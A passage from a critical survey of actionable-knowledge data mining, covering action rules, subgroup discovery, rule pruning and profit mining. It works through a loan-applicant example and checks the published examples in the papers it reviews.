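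Wang, Jiang and Tuzhilin (2006), in *Mining Actionable Patterns by Role Models*, look instead for the groups with the largest gains. A pattern qualifies if enough records need the action, enough role models support the estimate, and the gain is large enough. Adding a condition can raise or lower the role models' average, so a small gain doesn't rule out longer versions of a pattern. The search therefore uses an upper bound on the average, which never rises as conditions are added. If a pattern needs at least three role models and the candidates score 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the true average is 2.8 and the upper bound is the average of the best three, about 3.7 (the paper gives 3.6). If even the upper bound gives too small a gain, the program can skip every longer version of the pattern. On their data, requiring a gain of at least 3 cut the longest searches from about 700 seconds to 10.

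Those data were 5,895 teaching evaluations from a North American university between 1996 and 2003. Each had fourteen scores from 0 to 6 on areas such as organisation, feedback and fair grading, plus an overall score for whether the student would recommend the instructor. Wang and colleagues acted as their own experts. They listed seven actions, including longer office hours, more teaching assistants and a new textbook, and filled in 11 of the 98 cells, each with the widest range, 0 to 6.

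The top pattern concerned instructors who scored 0 both overall and on feedback, about 0.1 per cent of the data. Longer office hours and more help from assistants would raise their overall score from 0 to 5.12. The role models made up 98.68 per cent of all the evaluations.

That share looks more like a weakness, although Wang and colleagues take it as a strength because nearly everyone can serve as an example to the few who are doing badly. If an action could move the feedback score anywhere from 0 to 6, practically anyone with a feedback score counts as a role model, so the estimate of 5.12 is close to the average for the whole data set. It amounts to assuming that the worst instructors would become average. The estimate was also 5.12 for giving extra assistants to instructors who scored 0 on fair grading, and for the two remedies together.

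The fourth pattern is more informative, as only 10.89 per cent of the evaluations serve as role models. Its estimated gain is 3.71 for instructors with an overall rating of 2 who change the course content, change the textbook and add material from beyond it. The fifth pattern leaves out the extra material and has an estimated gain of 3.70, so on these estimates adding the material is hardly worth the effort.

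A simpler explanation for much of the gain is that students who dislike an instructor may mark everything down, in which case a better feedback score would not bring a better overall score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is only as good as the user's trust in the table and the historical data. They did not follow any instructor who had extended office hours.

### Meta-actions

An action rule may recommend high savings without naming anything a person could do to achieve them. In *Support Confidence and Utility of Action Rules Triggered by Meta-Actions*, Tzacheva, Sankar and colleagues (2016) address this with meta-actions, which are real interventions, such as changing the textbook, together with the attribute changes they trigger. Their method also uses an influence table, where each row lists the changes that one intervention triggers and the values that must stay the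 same.

For Ana, listing all the changes matters. "Save 2 thousand more" would bring her score to 0. If she gets the money by borrowing it from her uncle, her savings rise to 5 but her debt rises to 14, and the score is 5 − 7 + 1 = −1. A table with "borrow from a relative" as a row would show both changes. (It would also show a hole in the lender's formula. Every borrowed thousand adds half a point, so borrowing 4 thousand would get her approved with a debt higher than any in the table.)

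Tzacheva and colleagues use the table as a filter. A program first finds candidate action rules in the data, then checks each one against the meta-actions. In their worked example, one candidate changes attribute *c* from *c*₁ to *c*₂ while *b* stays at *b*₁, and two of the six meta-actions do the same. The other candidate changes *a* from *a*₂ to *a*₁. It passes because of three meta-actions that have no effect on *a*, since the check only tests for conflicts and there are none. The one meta-action that does make this change fails the check because it also involves *b*, which the rule does not mention. A stricter filter would keep a rule only if some intervention or combination of interventions produces every change in it.

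The stricter version would matter for their own experiment on mammograms, where the rules suggest how to "re-classify" breast tumours from malignant to benign. Such data mostly describe how a lump looks, and altering the image would not treat the cancer, so a rule with no treatment attached only describes benign tumours.

### Keeping the list

People can usually follow advice from a prepared list, whereas a third-class passenger on the *Titanic* could not follow advice to travel first class. Salleb-Aouissi and colleagues object that the action hierarchy only picks out patterns the user has provided for and finds no truly new actions. This seems right about the actions but a little harsh on the approach as a whole. Wang and colleagues' program was not given the combinations of actions or the people they suited, and the combinations it finds can be new to the person who wrote the list.

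The labour is a more serious problem, as the inventors of these methods acknowledged. Adomavicius and Tuzhilin noted that an application can have too many actions to list, that matching actions to patterns is hard work, and that both the actions and the patterns change over time. They argued that the tree solves this because a user can build it in stages and edit one branch at a time, but in the same paper they were still working out when and how to modify it. Their triggers react to new data, so if the lender stops accepting guarantors, no trigger fires and the advice to find one remains.

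Wang and colleagues point out that a program cannot tell what is actionable unless the user supplies knowledge, and that a user who could supply all of it would hardly need the program. Asking only for simple links between actions and attributes is a fair compromise. But an empty cell may mean that the action has no effect or that nobody knows, and the method treats both as no effect. The lender's staff might leave the debt column empty for the savings plan, when in practice Ana would fund the plan by paying off her debt more slowly.

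How much this matters depends on who is acting. A lender has a handful of products and can easily list them. Ana's possible actions include taking a second job and moving to a cheaper flat, and a lender's experts would miss many of them. They might still recognise a useful action when they saw a rule that suggested it.

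## Picking the association and subgroup rules worth acting on

The second older approach needs no list of actions. A program finds rules of the form "if condition, then outcome", and the lender's staff look through them for something they could act on. There are usually too many rules to read, so the research is largely about how to filter and rank them.

### Removing rules that narrower rules account for

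Liu, Hsu and Ma (2001) argued in *Identifying non-actionable association rules* that a statistically significant rule may still be useless for action. Their program removes rules in two stages, which Salleb-Aouissi and colleagues describe.

The first stage is a chi-squared test of whether a rule's condition and its outcome are independent. Coenen (2004), in *Chi-Squared Testing for Assessing Classification Rules*, gives the formula:

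χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E*

*O* is the number of records with a given combination, such as low savings and default, and *E* is the number expected if savings and default were unrelated. For a single condition and two outcomes, a rule passes at the usual 5 per cent level if χ² is above 3.84.

The second stage compares each remaining rule with its narrower versions, which have the same outcome and extra conditions. A rule with no narrower versions stays. For any other rule, the program sets aside the records that the surviving narrower versions cover, tests the rule again on the remaining records, and drops it if it is no longer significant.

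In the lender's table, the rule "low savings, then default" holds for 4 of 8 borrowers. Among the under-30s with low savings, it holds for 3 of 4. Without those four borrowers, the general rule covers only records 9 to 12, where one borrower in four defaulted. That rate of 25 per cent is below the overall default rate of 5 in 12 (about 42 per cent), so the general rule is dropped.

Twelve records are too few for a real chi-squared test. The general rule has a χ² of 0.69 and the narrower one 2.74, so neither would pass the first stage. With 120 borrowers in the same proportions, the values would be 6.9 and 27.4, and both rules would pass. The second stage would then remove the general rule because its χ² on the remaining 80 borrowers would be exactly 0.

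In a medical example from Salleb-Aouissi and colleagues, weakness predicts flu with 55 per cent confidence, weakness with a high temperature with 90 per cent, and weakness with a headache with 80 per cent. If no patient has both a temperature and a headache, the paper's support figures imply that only about one in five weak patients with neither symptom has flu. A doctor would do better to act on the two narrower rules than on the general one, and can add a third, that weakness without either symptom is probably not flu.

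The second stage removed an average of 34 per cent of the significant rules on 30 data sets. That leaves fewer rules to read, but Salleb-Aouissi and colleagues object that the method removes redundant rules and doesn't really identify actions. The lender's table supports their objection. The program dropped the rule about savings alone, which Ana could change, and kept the one that also depends on her age, which she can't. Dropping the savings rule was reasonable because nothing in the table links low savings to default among older borrowers, but the table has no older borrowers with high savings for comparison.

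Some of the surviving rules may also be flukes. Hämäläinen (*Assessing the statistical significance of association rules*, 2014) warns that support, confidence, other common measures and the usual pruning methods can all accept rules that arose by chance or reject real ones. Testing many conditions makes this worse. If a program tests 10,000 conditions unrelated to default, about 500 will appear significant at the 5 per cent level.

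### Searching for subgroups

Subgroup discovery looks for large groups in which a chosen outcome is unusually common. In *Generating Actionable Knowledge by Expert-Guided Subgroup Discovery*, Gamberger and Lavrač (2002) wanted to use it to choose whom to screen for heart disease and whom to send an advertisement.

The SD program builds rules one condition at a time. It first scores each condition on its own, such as "under 30", and keeps a short list of the best, 20 by default. It then adds each available condition to each rule on the list, scores the longer rules and again keeps the best. It stops when no addition improves the list, typically after two to five rounds. This method, called beam search, is much faster than trying every combination, but it can miss the best rule.

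The score is

*q* = TP / (FP + *g*)

The true positives, TP, are the records that match the rule and have the outcome. The false positives, FP, match the rule but lack the outcome. The user chooses *g*. When *g* is small, each false positive lowers the score a lot, so narrow, accurate rules come out on top. A larger *g* favours broader ones. Here are three rules for predicting default in the lender's table:

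| Rule covers | TP | FP | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | *q* with *g* = 1 | *q* with *g* = 20 | Weighted relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 with low savings | 3 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 1.50 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Low savings | 4 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Everybody | 5 | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

The true-positive rate is the share of all defaulters that the rule catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of all repayers that it wrongly catches. When *g* is 20, a rule that covers everybody ranks first, which is no use. Gamberger and Lavrač suggest keeping *g* below the number of records.

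The last column needs no *g*. Lavrač, Cestnik and colleagues (2004), in *Decision Support Through Subgroup Discovery*, recommend this measure and define it as

WRAcc = (share of records matching the condition) × (confidence − overall rate of the outcome)

For under-30s with low savings, the weighted relative accuracy is 4/12 × (0.75 − 0.42), or 0.11. Multiplying the gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates by the shares of defaulters and repayers gives the same number, 0.46 × 5/12 × 7/12. The rule "if savings are 15, the borrower repays" has 100 per cent confidence but scores only 0.035 because it covers just one borrower.

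SD could also have used a simpler score, TP − *c* × FP, where *c* is the number of extra true positives needed to make up for one false positive. Gamberger and Lavrač found this score easier to interpret but worse for the search. Adding a condition can only remove records from a rule, so a rule must cover many records at first to score well in the end. If *c* is high, the simpler score fills the list in the first round with small rules that have few or no false positives and no room to improve. In the heart-disease data, the rules without false positives covered about twice as many ill patients when SD used the ratio instead.

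### Why not a decision tree?

A decision tree sorts each record into one final group through a series of questions. Gamberger and Lavrač thought trees a poor guide for a screening programme or a mailing, because the questions that best separate the classes may not describe the people one is looking for. Using the whole tree would also require a doctor to classify everyone in town, which isn't practical. Their objection applies to choosing whom to approach, and doesn't rule out using a tree to find a change for someone already known, as Ling, Yang and their co-authors did.

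Most rule learners use a covering algorithm, which finds a rule, deletes the cases it explains, and looks for the next rule in the remaining cases. This can make them miss useful rules that share cases with earlier ones. Suppose the first rule for default is "under 30 with low savings", so the program deletes records 1, 2 and 3. The two borrowers who owed 14 thousand, records 1 and 12, both defaulted. Only record 12 is left to support a rule about that debt, so the program might well discard the rule.

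The version that Lavrač and colleagues use for subgroups keeps covered cases at a reduced weight instead of deleting them. A case that *i* rules already cover counts as 1/(*i* + 1), so record 1 would count as a half and the rule about debt would cover a weighted total of 1.5 defaulters. The subgroups can then overlap, which is redundant for prediction, but a doctor or an advertiser may find it useful to have several ways to recognise the same people.

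### Heart patients, yoghurt and a fizzy drink

*Expert-Guided Subgroup Discovery* (Gamberger and Lavrac, 2002) applied SD to the records of 238 patients at a heart institute in Zagreb, about half of whom had coronary heart disease. The others were mostly people whose doctors had suspected it, so the rules' false-positive rates don't apply to the general population. The researchers tried values of *g* from 0.5 to 100 and showed a medical expert 15 to 20 rules for each of three stages of diagnosis: the patient's history, laboratory tests and a resting electrocardiogram. The history alone produced no interesting rules until they analysed men and women separately.

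The expert chose five groups, which the researchers then checked on 70 new people from the same hospital, 50 ill and 20 not:

| Group | Ill caught, first 238 | Healthy caught, first 238 | Ill caught, 70 new | Healthy caught, 70 new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men over 46 with a family history | 47.5% | 26.8% | 84.8% | 77.8% |
| Women over 63 with body mass index over 25 | 48.4% | 6.7% | 41.2% | 27.3% |
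| Over 53, cholesterol over 6.1, body mass index under 30 | 28.8% | 9.4% | 36.0% | 20.0% |
| Cholesterol over 5.6, fibrinogen over 3.7, body mass index under 30 | 32.4% | 12.6% | 42.0% | 15.0% |
| Thickened left heart chamber | 23.4% | 5.5% | 82.0% | 40.0% |

About 90 per cent of the ill people in the new sample fell into at least one group, and Gamberger and Lavrac count the groups as successful at finding patients. But the first two groups alone also took in half of the healthy people, since their percentages fit 7 of 9 healthy men and 3 of 11 healthy women. The first group did worst. By the same arithmetic, 33 of the 42 new men (79 per cent) were ill, compared with 80 per cent of the men in the group, so knowing that a man belonged to it gave the doctor almost no information about whether he was ill. The share of ill people with a thickened chamber also rose from 23 to 82 per cent, so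 the new patients were probably quite unlike the earlier ones.

The expert wanted groups that included at least 20 per cent of the ill and preferably under 10 per cent of the healthy, but cared most that the conditions made medical sense together. For each of the five groups the expert chose, the search found rules or mixtures of rules with a better trade-off between the two rates. The expert's rules had at most three conditions and used cheap tests, whereas one of the best rules for the laboratory stage had five conditions.

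Lavrač and colleagues also describe two marketing studies, both based on a survey of 2,013 people about 300 brands. To avoid tiring them, the researchers asked each person about only 15 brands, so about 100 people answered for each brand. A rule learner predicted the missing answers from information such as age, newspapers and habits.

The first study was about mailing people who did not yet use a certain yoghurt. If each potential customer reached brings an average profit *p* and each wasted letter costs *c*, then

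profit = *p* × TP − *c* × FP

and the analyst picks the subgroup with the highest total. Lavrač and colleagues illustrate *p* with a letter that costs $1. If 1 per cent of potential customers respond and spend $1,000 each, *p* is $9. The lender could use the same sum to decide who should get a letter offering debt advice. Writing only to under-30s with low savings would earn 3*p* − *c*, and writing to all twelve borrowers 5*p* − 7*c*. Writing to everybody is better as soon as *p* is more than three times *c*, so at 9 to 1 the lender wouldn't need a rule. They give no results from an actual yoghurt mailing.

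In the second study, a fizzy-drink maker wanted to find people who did not know or use its brand but drank similar ones, excluding regular drinkers of one dominant rival. The researchers replaced the if-then rules with a list of the traits that were significantly more common in this group. These people did not care about good commercials, a product's good name or its popularity, and they read the *Evening News*. The list looked useless until the marketing expert recognised the group as "store-brand consumers", who buy plain supermarket products and might respond to low-key advertising.

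It is a good example of what a person can add to a list of rules, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. About 19 in 20 of the answers for each brand were predicted from the same traits that the researchers then tested, so a trait that the rule learner relied on would tend to come out as significant. The test also counted 2,013 people, when only about 100 had answered for each brand.

### A grid of rules

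Another way to bring in the expert is to change how the rules are displayed. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2005) built Opportunity Map, an interactive grid modelled on charts that quality engineers use, with attributes as columns and outcomes as rows. The user moves actionable attributes to the left and the most important outcomes to the top, so the cells to read first are in the top left corner. Opening a cell shows the attribute's values, the rules that involve it, their support and confidence, and the original records.

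The lender would put default in the top row, savings and debt on the left, and age on the right. This lets the user keep changeable attributes in view, whereas Liu, Hsu and Ma's test doesn't account for whether an attribute can be changed.

Motorola tried the system on 100,000 records with more than 500 attributes and 15 outcomes. Its engineers thought the system found useful rules, but their opinion is the only evaluation that Salleb-Aouissi and colleagues report. Salleb-Aouissi and colleagues also question whether the display still works as the number of rules and attributes grows. A display with 500 columns and 15 rows already has 7,500 cells. The title of a follow-up, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2006), *Opportunity map*, describes a deployed system for "identifying causes of failure", but a high-confidence rule does not necessarily identify a cause.

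### Ranking rules by profit

In *Profit Mining*, Wang, Zhou and Han use rules that each recommend an item and a price. They rank these rules by profit per recommendation, which is the total profit from a rule's past sales divided by the number of customers who match its condition. The best offer to a perfume buyer is therefore not necessarily lipstick, the most likely sale, or a diamond, the most profitable one.

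Their program then prunes in the opposite direction from Liu, Hsu and Ma's. High-profit rules are often based on only a few sales, so the program merges narrow rules into a more general one whenever the general rule's estimated profit from the same customers is at least as high. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic for rules based on few sales.

To count a sale at a new price, the method assumes that a customer who bought something would also have bought it on better terms. This is reasonable for a straight discount, but the paper's opening example needs a stronger assumption. A hundred customers bought one pack of eggs for $1, for a total profit of $50, and another hundred bought four packs for $3.20, for a total profit of $120. Offering the next 200 customers only the four-pack should therefore make a profit of $240. But someone who wanted one pack may not want four, and the paper later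 says that paying more for unwanted quantity is not a better deal.

The researchers tested the method on 100,000 artificial transactions. In the easier of two data sets, with two items to recommend, it picked an acceptable item and price 95 per cent of the time and earned 76 per cent of the profit in the held-back transactions. The scoring gave no credit for extra sales, so the maximum was 100 per cent and 76 can be a good result. When the researchers assumed that many customers would buy two or three times as much at a lower price, the profit figure rose to as much as 223 per cent, but the increase came from that assumption. A method that copied the most similar past customers was right almost every time on low-profit sales but less than 10 per cent of the time on high-profit ones. These tests all checked offers against purchases that customers had made without any recommendation, so they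 measure how well the program predicts sales, not whether an offer would cause one.

### Whom to approach and what to change

Lavrač and colleagues distinguish actionable rules, which help to find people, from operational rules, which also help to influence them. If people who read a certain newspaper and live in a certain area tend not to know a company's brand, the company can't change what they read, but it can advertise in the paper, so the rule is actionable. If people who received the company's catalogue tend to know the brand, the company can send out more catalogues, so the rule is operational. Lavrač and colleagues consider operational rules the most valuable.

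Sending more catalogues will increase the number of people who have one, but it may not increase the number who know the brand, since the company may have sent the first catalogues to existing customers who already knew it. Their heart-disease rule, which covers people over 63 with a body mass index over 25, has the same problem. They call it operational because a patient can leave the group by dieting, but leaving the group only helps if the weight was contributing to the disease, which the rule can't establish.

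Two of the other heart-disease groups have a body mass index *under* 30 as a condition, so a patient could leave either group by gaining weight, which no doctor would advise. Gamberger and Lavrac's expert took this condition as a sign that high cholesterol matters even when obesity isn't the cause. In the group of men over 46 with a family history, neither condition can change. The researchers listed smoking, stress, high blood pressure and excess weight as more common among its ill members, and a doctor could start with these, but they are not part of the rule.

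For Ana, the rule left after pruning is "under 30 with low savings, then default". It doesn't describe anyone who repaid, so she can't tell from it how much to save or whether saving would be enough. She would need at least one more rule, about borrowers her age who did repay.

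## Building action rules from pairs of contrasting rules

Ana matches the rule "under 30 with low savings, then default". The lender's table also supports "under 30 with high savings, then repay", which has the same age condition and the opposite outcome. Combining the two gives an action rule: among borrowers under 30, a move from low to high savings goes with a move from default to repayment. A program can pair the rules, so nobody has to list possible actions beforehand or search hundreds of rules for such pairs.

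### The first algorithm

Ras and Wieczorkowska introduced action rules in 2000 as a way for a bank to earn more from its existing customers. They explained the algorithm on eight customers, who form four identical pairs:

| Customers | *a* (stable) | *b* (flexible) | *c* (stable) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x3 | 0 | S | 0 | low |
| x2, x4 | 0 | R | 1 | low |
| x5, x6 | 2 | P | 2 | low |
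| x7, x8 | 2 | S | 2 | high |

The bank can change *b*, which might be a type of account, but not *a* or *c*.

The program begins by looking for reducts. A reduct is a set of attributes that determines every record's outcome and would no longer do so without any one of its members. Here *a* and *b* form one reduct, and *b* and *c* form another. The user can exclude reducts with too many stable attributes and pairs of reducts that overlap too much. From the rest, the program derives the shortest rules it can:

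- Profit is low if *a* = 0, if *c* = 0, if *c* = 1, if *b* = R, or if *b* = P.
- Profit is high if *a* = 2 and *b* = S, or if *b* = S and *c* = 2.

It then compares each low-profit rule with each high-profit rule, drops pairs that disagree on a stable attribute, and reads the change off the flexible ones. "If *b* = P, low" and "if *a* = 2 and *b* = S, high" differ on *b*, which gives

(*b*, P → S) ⇒ (profit, low → high)

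This applies to x5 and x6. If the bank moved them to S, they would have the same values as x7 and x8.

The same high-profit rule also pairs with "if *b* = R, low", which gives (*b*, R → S). Ras and Wieczorkowska don't list this action rule, and it would be bad advice. It applies to x2 and x4, who have *a* = 0, and every customer with *a* = 0 is low-profit, including two who already have S. The algorithm as printed would reject it because both rules in a pair must have identical stable conditions. But the algorithm would also reject the action rule for x5 and x6, because only one of the two rules in that pair has a condition on *a*. The published example works only with a looser check, which would also allow the bad action rule.

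Another example in the same paper shows the problem more directly. There *a* is flexible, and *b* and *c* are stable:

| Customer | *c* | *a* | *b* | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | low |
| x2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | low |
| x3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | high |
| x4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | low |

The rules "if *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, low" and "if *c* = 2 and *a* = 2, high" combine into (*a*, 1 → 2) ⇒ (profit, low → high). Both x1 and x4 match the low-profit rule. Ras and Wieczorkowska write that the action rule will certainly support the higher ranking for x1 "but only possibly for x4". After the change, x1 would be identical to x3, but x4 has *c* = 1 and the high-profit rule requires *c* = 2. The only customer with *c* = 1 and *a* = 2 is x2, who is low-profit, so "possibly" seems to overstate the chance that x4 would become high-profit.

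Ras and Wieczorkowska also tried the algorithm on 20,000 records from a bank with more than 10 million customers and found many usable pairs of rules. The action rule they print recommends lowering an attribute called A75 from above 640.50 to 640.50 or less, which should move a customer from profit class 1 to class 3. They don't explain what A75 is, and they report no case of the bank acting on a rule, so the test gives no evidence that the advice works.

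They also suggest using action rules defensively. If a rival might tempt a customer away, a bank can use an action rule to find an offer that moves the customer down to a less profitable class, which is better than losing them.

### Extended action rules

The remedy for x4 is to write the missing stable condition into the action rule. Extended action rules, which Raś and Tsay introduced in 2003 with a system called DEAR, do this. Raś, Wyrzykowska and Wasyluk, in *ARAS*, explain the construction with two rules, one for the worse outcome *d*₁ and one for the better outcome *d*₂:

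*a*₁ ∧ *b*₁ ∧ *c*₁ ∧ *e*₁ → *d*₁

*a*₁ ∧ *b*₂ ∧ *g*₂ ∧ *h*₂ → *d*₂

Attributes *a*, *c* and *g* are stable, and *b*, *e* and *h* are flexible. The extended rule is

[*a*₁ ∧ *g*₂ ∧ (*b*, *b*₁ → *b*₂) ∧ (*h*, → *h*₂)] ⇒ (*d*, *d*₁ → *d*₂)

Both rules share *a*₁, so it stays as a condition. Only the better rule contains *g*₂ and *h*₂. Nobody can change *g*, so the advice applies only to people who already have *g*₂. The attribute *h* is flexible, so the person has to move to *h*₂ from whatever value they have now. The conditions *c*₁ and *e*₁ appear only in the worse rule, so they drop out.

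Raś, Tzacheva and Tsay give an everyday example of an attribute like *h*. A grocer's European customers bring an average profit, while those who buy kefir bring an excellent one. The action rule is that European customers should start buying kefir. The shop stopped ordering kefir a month ago, so the manager knows to order it again.

In the four-customer example, the extended rule is [*c* = 2 ∧ (*a*, 1 → 2)] ⇒ (profit, low → high), which covers x1 but not x4. In the eight-customer example, the extra condition *a* = 2 excludes x2 and x4, which would otherwise receive bad advice.

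A condition on a stable attribute is easy to omit when combining two rules into an action rule. In *Tree-based Algorithms for Action Rules Discovery*, Raś, Tsay and Dardzińska use data on twelve customers to derive an extended rule for changing *b* from 1 to 3 when *a* = 2, with a support of 4 and a confidence of 100 per cent. But the high-profit rule they build it from also requires *c* = 2, and *c* is stable, so by their own definition the action rule should include this condition. Adding it reduces the support to 2. The two excluded customers have *c* = 1, and another rule from the same table predicts low profit for anyone with *a* = 2 and *c* = 1, whatever their value of *b*.

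### Support and confidence, several ways

An action rule has a "before" half and an "after" half, and researchers have combined the figures for the two halves in different ways. Sýkora and Kliegr use the simplest definitions. If *r*₁ is the rule for the worse outcome and *r*₂ the rule for the better one,

support = min(support of *r*₁, support of *r*₂)

confidence = confidence of *r*₁ × confidence of *r*₂

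Each half of Ana's action rule has a support of 3 and a confidence of 0.75, so the whole rule has a support of 3 and a confidence of 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.56.

Oueslati, Laberge and colleagues (2024), in *Mining Action Rules for Defect Reduction Planning*, explain the product by pairing every record that matches the "before" half with every record that matches the "after" half. The product is the fraction of these pairs that go from the worse outcome to the better one. The lender's table has four young borrowers with low savings and four with high savings, which makes 16 pairs. In 9 of them the first borrower defaulted and the second repaid, so the product is 9/16, or about 0.56.

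Ana's estimated chance of repaying after she saves is the second factor alone, 0.75, not the product. The product is still a rough check on whether the two groups differ. If savings made no difference, both groups would repay at the same rate *q*, and the product would be (1 − *q*) × *q*, which is never more than 0.25. So if an action rule's confidence is above 0.25, its "after" group did better than its "before" group.

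Other definitions give different numbers. Tsay and Raś, in *Discovering the concise set of actionable patterns*, report a separate support for each half. The table applies five definitions to Ana's rule.

| Defined by | Support | Confidence | Ana's support | Ana's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sýkora and Kliegr | the smaller of the two rules' supports | product of the two confidences | 3 | 0.56 |
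| Raś, Tsay and Dardzińska | defaulters matching the "before" half | their share of everyone matching it × confidence of the "after" rule | 3 | 0.56 |
| Tsay and Raś | one figure for each half | product of the two confidences | 3 and 3 | 0.56 |
| Raś, Tzacheva and Tsay | defaulters with the old value, if some repayer has the new value and the same stable values | their share of everyone with the old value | 3 | 0.38 |
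| Raś, Wyrzykowska and Wasyluk | all defaulters with the right stable values | confidence of the "after" rule, lowered if other rules would move some of them to a third outcome | 4 | 0.75 |

The first two definitions give the same support for Ana only because the two halves are the same size. If 20 young borrowers with low savings had defaulted and only one young saver had repaid, the support would be 1 by the first definition and 20 by the second.

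The fourth definition gives the same confidence for one success as for many. If only one of the four young savers had repaid, the confidence would still be 3/8, or 0.38, while the product would fall to 0.19. The fifth definition counts record 5, a young borrower who already had high savings but defaulted. Raś, Wyrzykowska and Wasyluk give a second formula, much like the one in *Tree-based Algorithms*, and state that the two are equivalent, but they give different values for Ana.

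Even within one paper, the figures may not match the definitions. The two halves of Sýkora and Kliegr's rule about boarding port and class on the *Titanic* have supports of 10 and 6 per cent and confidences of 55 and 86 per cent. By the paper's definitions, the action rule should have a support of 6 per cent and a confidence of 0.55 × 0.86, or 47 per cent. The paper reports a support of 5 per cent and a confidence of 59 per cent (58 per cent in the introduction). It is therefore safer to recompute both figures from the two halves before comparing action rules from different papers.

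### Two rules the data cannot separate

The lender's table gives Ana another action rule, which recommends that borrowers under 30 lower their debt from high to low. This rule and the one that recommends both raising savings and lowering debt also have a support of 3 and a confidence of 0.56. Each rule compares the same two groups of people, because the young borrowers with high savings are the ones with low debt. No definition of support or confidence could distinguish the rules, and more data would help only if it included young borrowers with high savings and high debt, or with low savings and low debt.

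The rules are not equally useful to Ana, however. If she raises her savings to 5 thousand, the lowest amount that counts as high, the lender approves her. If she pays her debt down to 9 thousand, which counts as low, her score is −0.5, and the lender still refuses her. This can happen because action rules are derived from past outcomes, not from the formula.

Only the rule that recommends both changes would put her in a group where three of the four young borrowers repaid. With either change alone, she would not resemble anyone in the "after" group.

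### Fewer pairs to compare

A rule learner can produce a thousand classification rules, and comparing each with every other takes about a million checks. Before comparing any, Raś, Tsay and Dardzińska's DEAR 2.2 splits the rules by the stable attribute with the fewest values, then by the next one, and finally by outcome. A rule that doesn't mention an attribute goes into every branch for it. If all the rules in a branch have the same outcome, the program skips that branch because it contains nothing to pair. The lender's rules would split by age band, so the program would never compare a rule about under-30s with one about older borrowers.

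ARAS, a system by Raś, Wyrzykowska and Wasyluk, instead starts from each rule that predicts the desired outcome and compares it only with rules for other outcomes. With *n* rules, *k* of which predict the desired outcome, this takes about *k* × *n* comparisons instead of *n* × *n*. For *n* = 1,000 and *k* = 50, that is 50,000 comparisons instead of a million.

A test of ARAS used the records of 758 patients with liver disease at a Warsaw clinic. It looked for ways to move patients from curable chronic hepatitis to acute hepatitis without using attributes from invasive tests. The two published rules differ only in their advice on alkaline phosphatase, a blood enzyme. One recommends raising it from normal to above normal, and the other recommends lowering it from normal to below normal. The choice is left to the doctor. Both rules would make a normal result abnormal, so a sensible doctor would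 probably reject both. The rules describe how the records of the two groups differ, and an abnormal enzyme level is more likely to be a sign of acute hepatitis than a way to recover from the chronic kind.

Besides being slow, the search can return a large number of rules. Sýkora and Kliegr tested their Python package on the *Titanic* passengers with a minimum confidence of 50 per cent for the classification rules. The strict mode, which requires both rules to mention the same attributes, found 105 action rules. The extended mode, which also accepts attributes that only one rule mentions, found 2,443 and took more than 100 times as long. Sorting the rules into a tree made both modes faster. Sýkora and Kliegr don't report whether the extra 2,338 rules were any good, so someone would have to read them, and action rules were supposed to make that unnecessary.

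When data has too many columns for an exhaustive search, the classification rules can instead be extracted from a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote. On the *Titanic* data, the forest took at least a minute and yielded no action rules, while the exhaustive search took half a second and led to 13. On hearing-clinic data, the exhaustive search failed and the forest did produce action rules. Three of the printed rules, all for patients over 60, recommend changing a history of noise exposure from yes to no, and three others recommend changing it from no to yes. The rules could recommend these changes because the history had been marked as flexible, even though patients can't undo past exposure and shouldn't seek out new exposure.

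### Chaining rules to lower the cost

An action rule can contain one change that costs far more than the others. Raś, Tzacheva and Tsay propose looking for a second action rule whose *result* is that expensive change, and substituting its cheaper steps. If the original rule requires (*b*, *v* → *w*), and another rule is

(*e*, *s* → *t*) ⇒ (*b*, *v* → *w*)

then changing *e* can take the place of changing *b*. The program repeats this until the total cost is below a limit that the user sets. It uses A\*, a standard search method for finding cheap paths. The costs are the expert estimates for each change of value.

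Each link in the chain adds another assumption that a pattern in the data is causal, and that assumption can be wrong. In the lender's table, the action rule "lower debt from high to low, and savings go from low to high" has a support of 4 and a confidence of 1 among the under-30s. If an expert had rated saving as hard and paying off debt as easy, the program would recommend that Ana pay off debt as an easier way to build up her savings, but the repayments would use up her savings.

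The papers disagree about how chaining affects support. In *Tree-based Algorithms*, Raś, Tsay and Dardzińska state that the same records support both the old rule and the new one. Raś, Tzacheva and Tsay warn that support may become too low for the rule to be useful. The warning seems right, since a person who matches the first rule may not match the second.

### Mining the table directly

Programs that pair classification rules can only use the rules that a learner has found, and most learners stop at the shortest ones. On a table of nine customers, Raś, Tzacheva and Tsay got five action rules from the six shortest classification rules and eight from all nineteen.

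*Mining action rules from scratch*, published by He and colleagues in 2005, presents a way around this. Tsay and Raś describe the method as a search through the data for every action rule that meets limits on support, confidence and cost. It allows changes to stable attributes but gives them a very high cost. Tsay and Raś object that this wastes computation considering changes that the program will later reject.

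The program StrategyGenerator directly compares records that have the worse outcome with records that have the better one. It starts with single changes, such as (*b*, 1 → 2), and accepts a change as a rule if both supports and the confidence are high enough. It discards a change if either support is too low, since adding conditions can't raise it. It combines the remaining changes in twos, then in threes, and so on. On a table of eight customers, it found four action rules, whereas DEAR found one.

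All four rules have a confidence of 100 per cent, which can mean little in a small table. Three of them have a right support of one customer in eight, and that customer is always x6. The fourth, (*b*, 1 → 2), which DEAR also found, has the most support. But all three low-profit customers with *b* = 1 have *a* = 2, both high-profit customers with *b* = 2 have *a* = 0, and *a* is stable. The best-supported rule therefore recommends that customers with *a* = 2 copy customers with *a* = 0, much as if Ana were to follow the example of the borrowers over 30.

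SCARI (Sikora, Matyszok and Wróbel, 2021) builds a few good rules instead of listing all that qualify. It adds one change at a time to a rule, choosing the one that best separates the two outcomes. It then removes any part whose absence doesn't make the rule worse, and looks for another rule to cover the remaining records. The user can start from the undesired outcome or the desired one. On 16 data sets, SCARI produced an average of 16 rules when started from one outcome and 21 from the other, against 3,308 for ARED, an earlier program. The two halves of SCARI's rules were also more accurate, at about 0.9, against 0.54 and 0.69 for ARED's.

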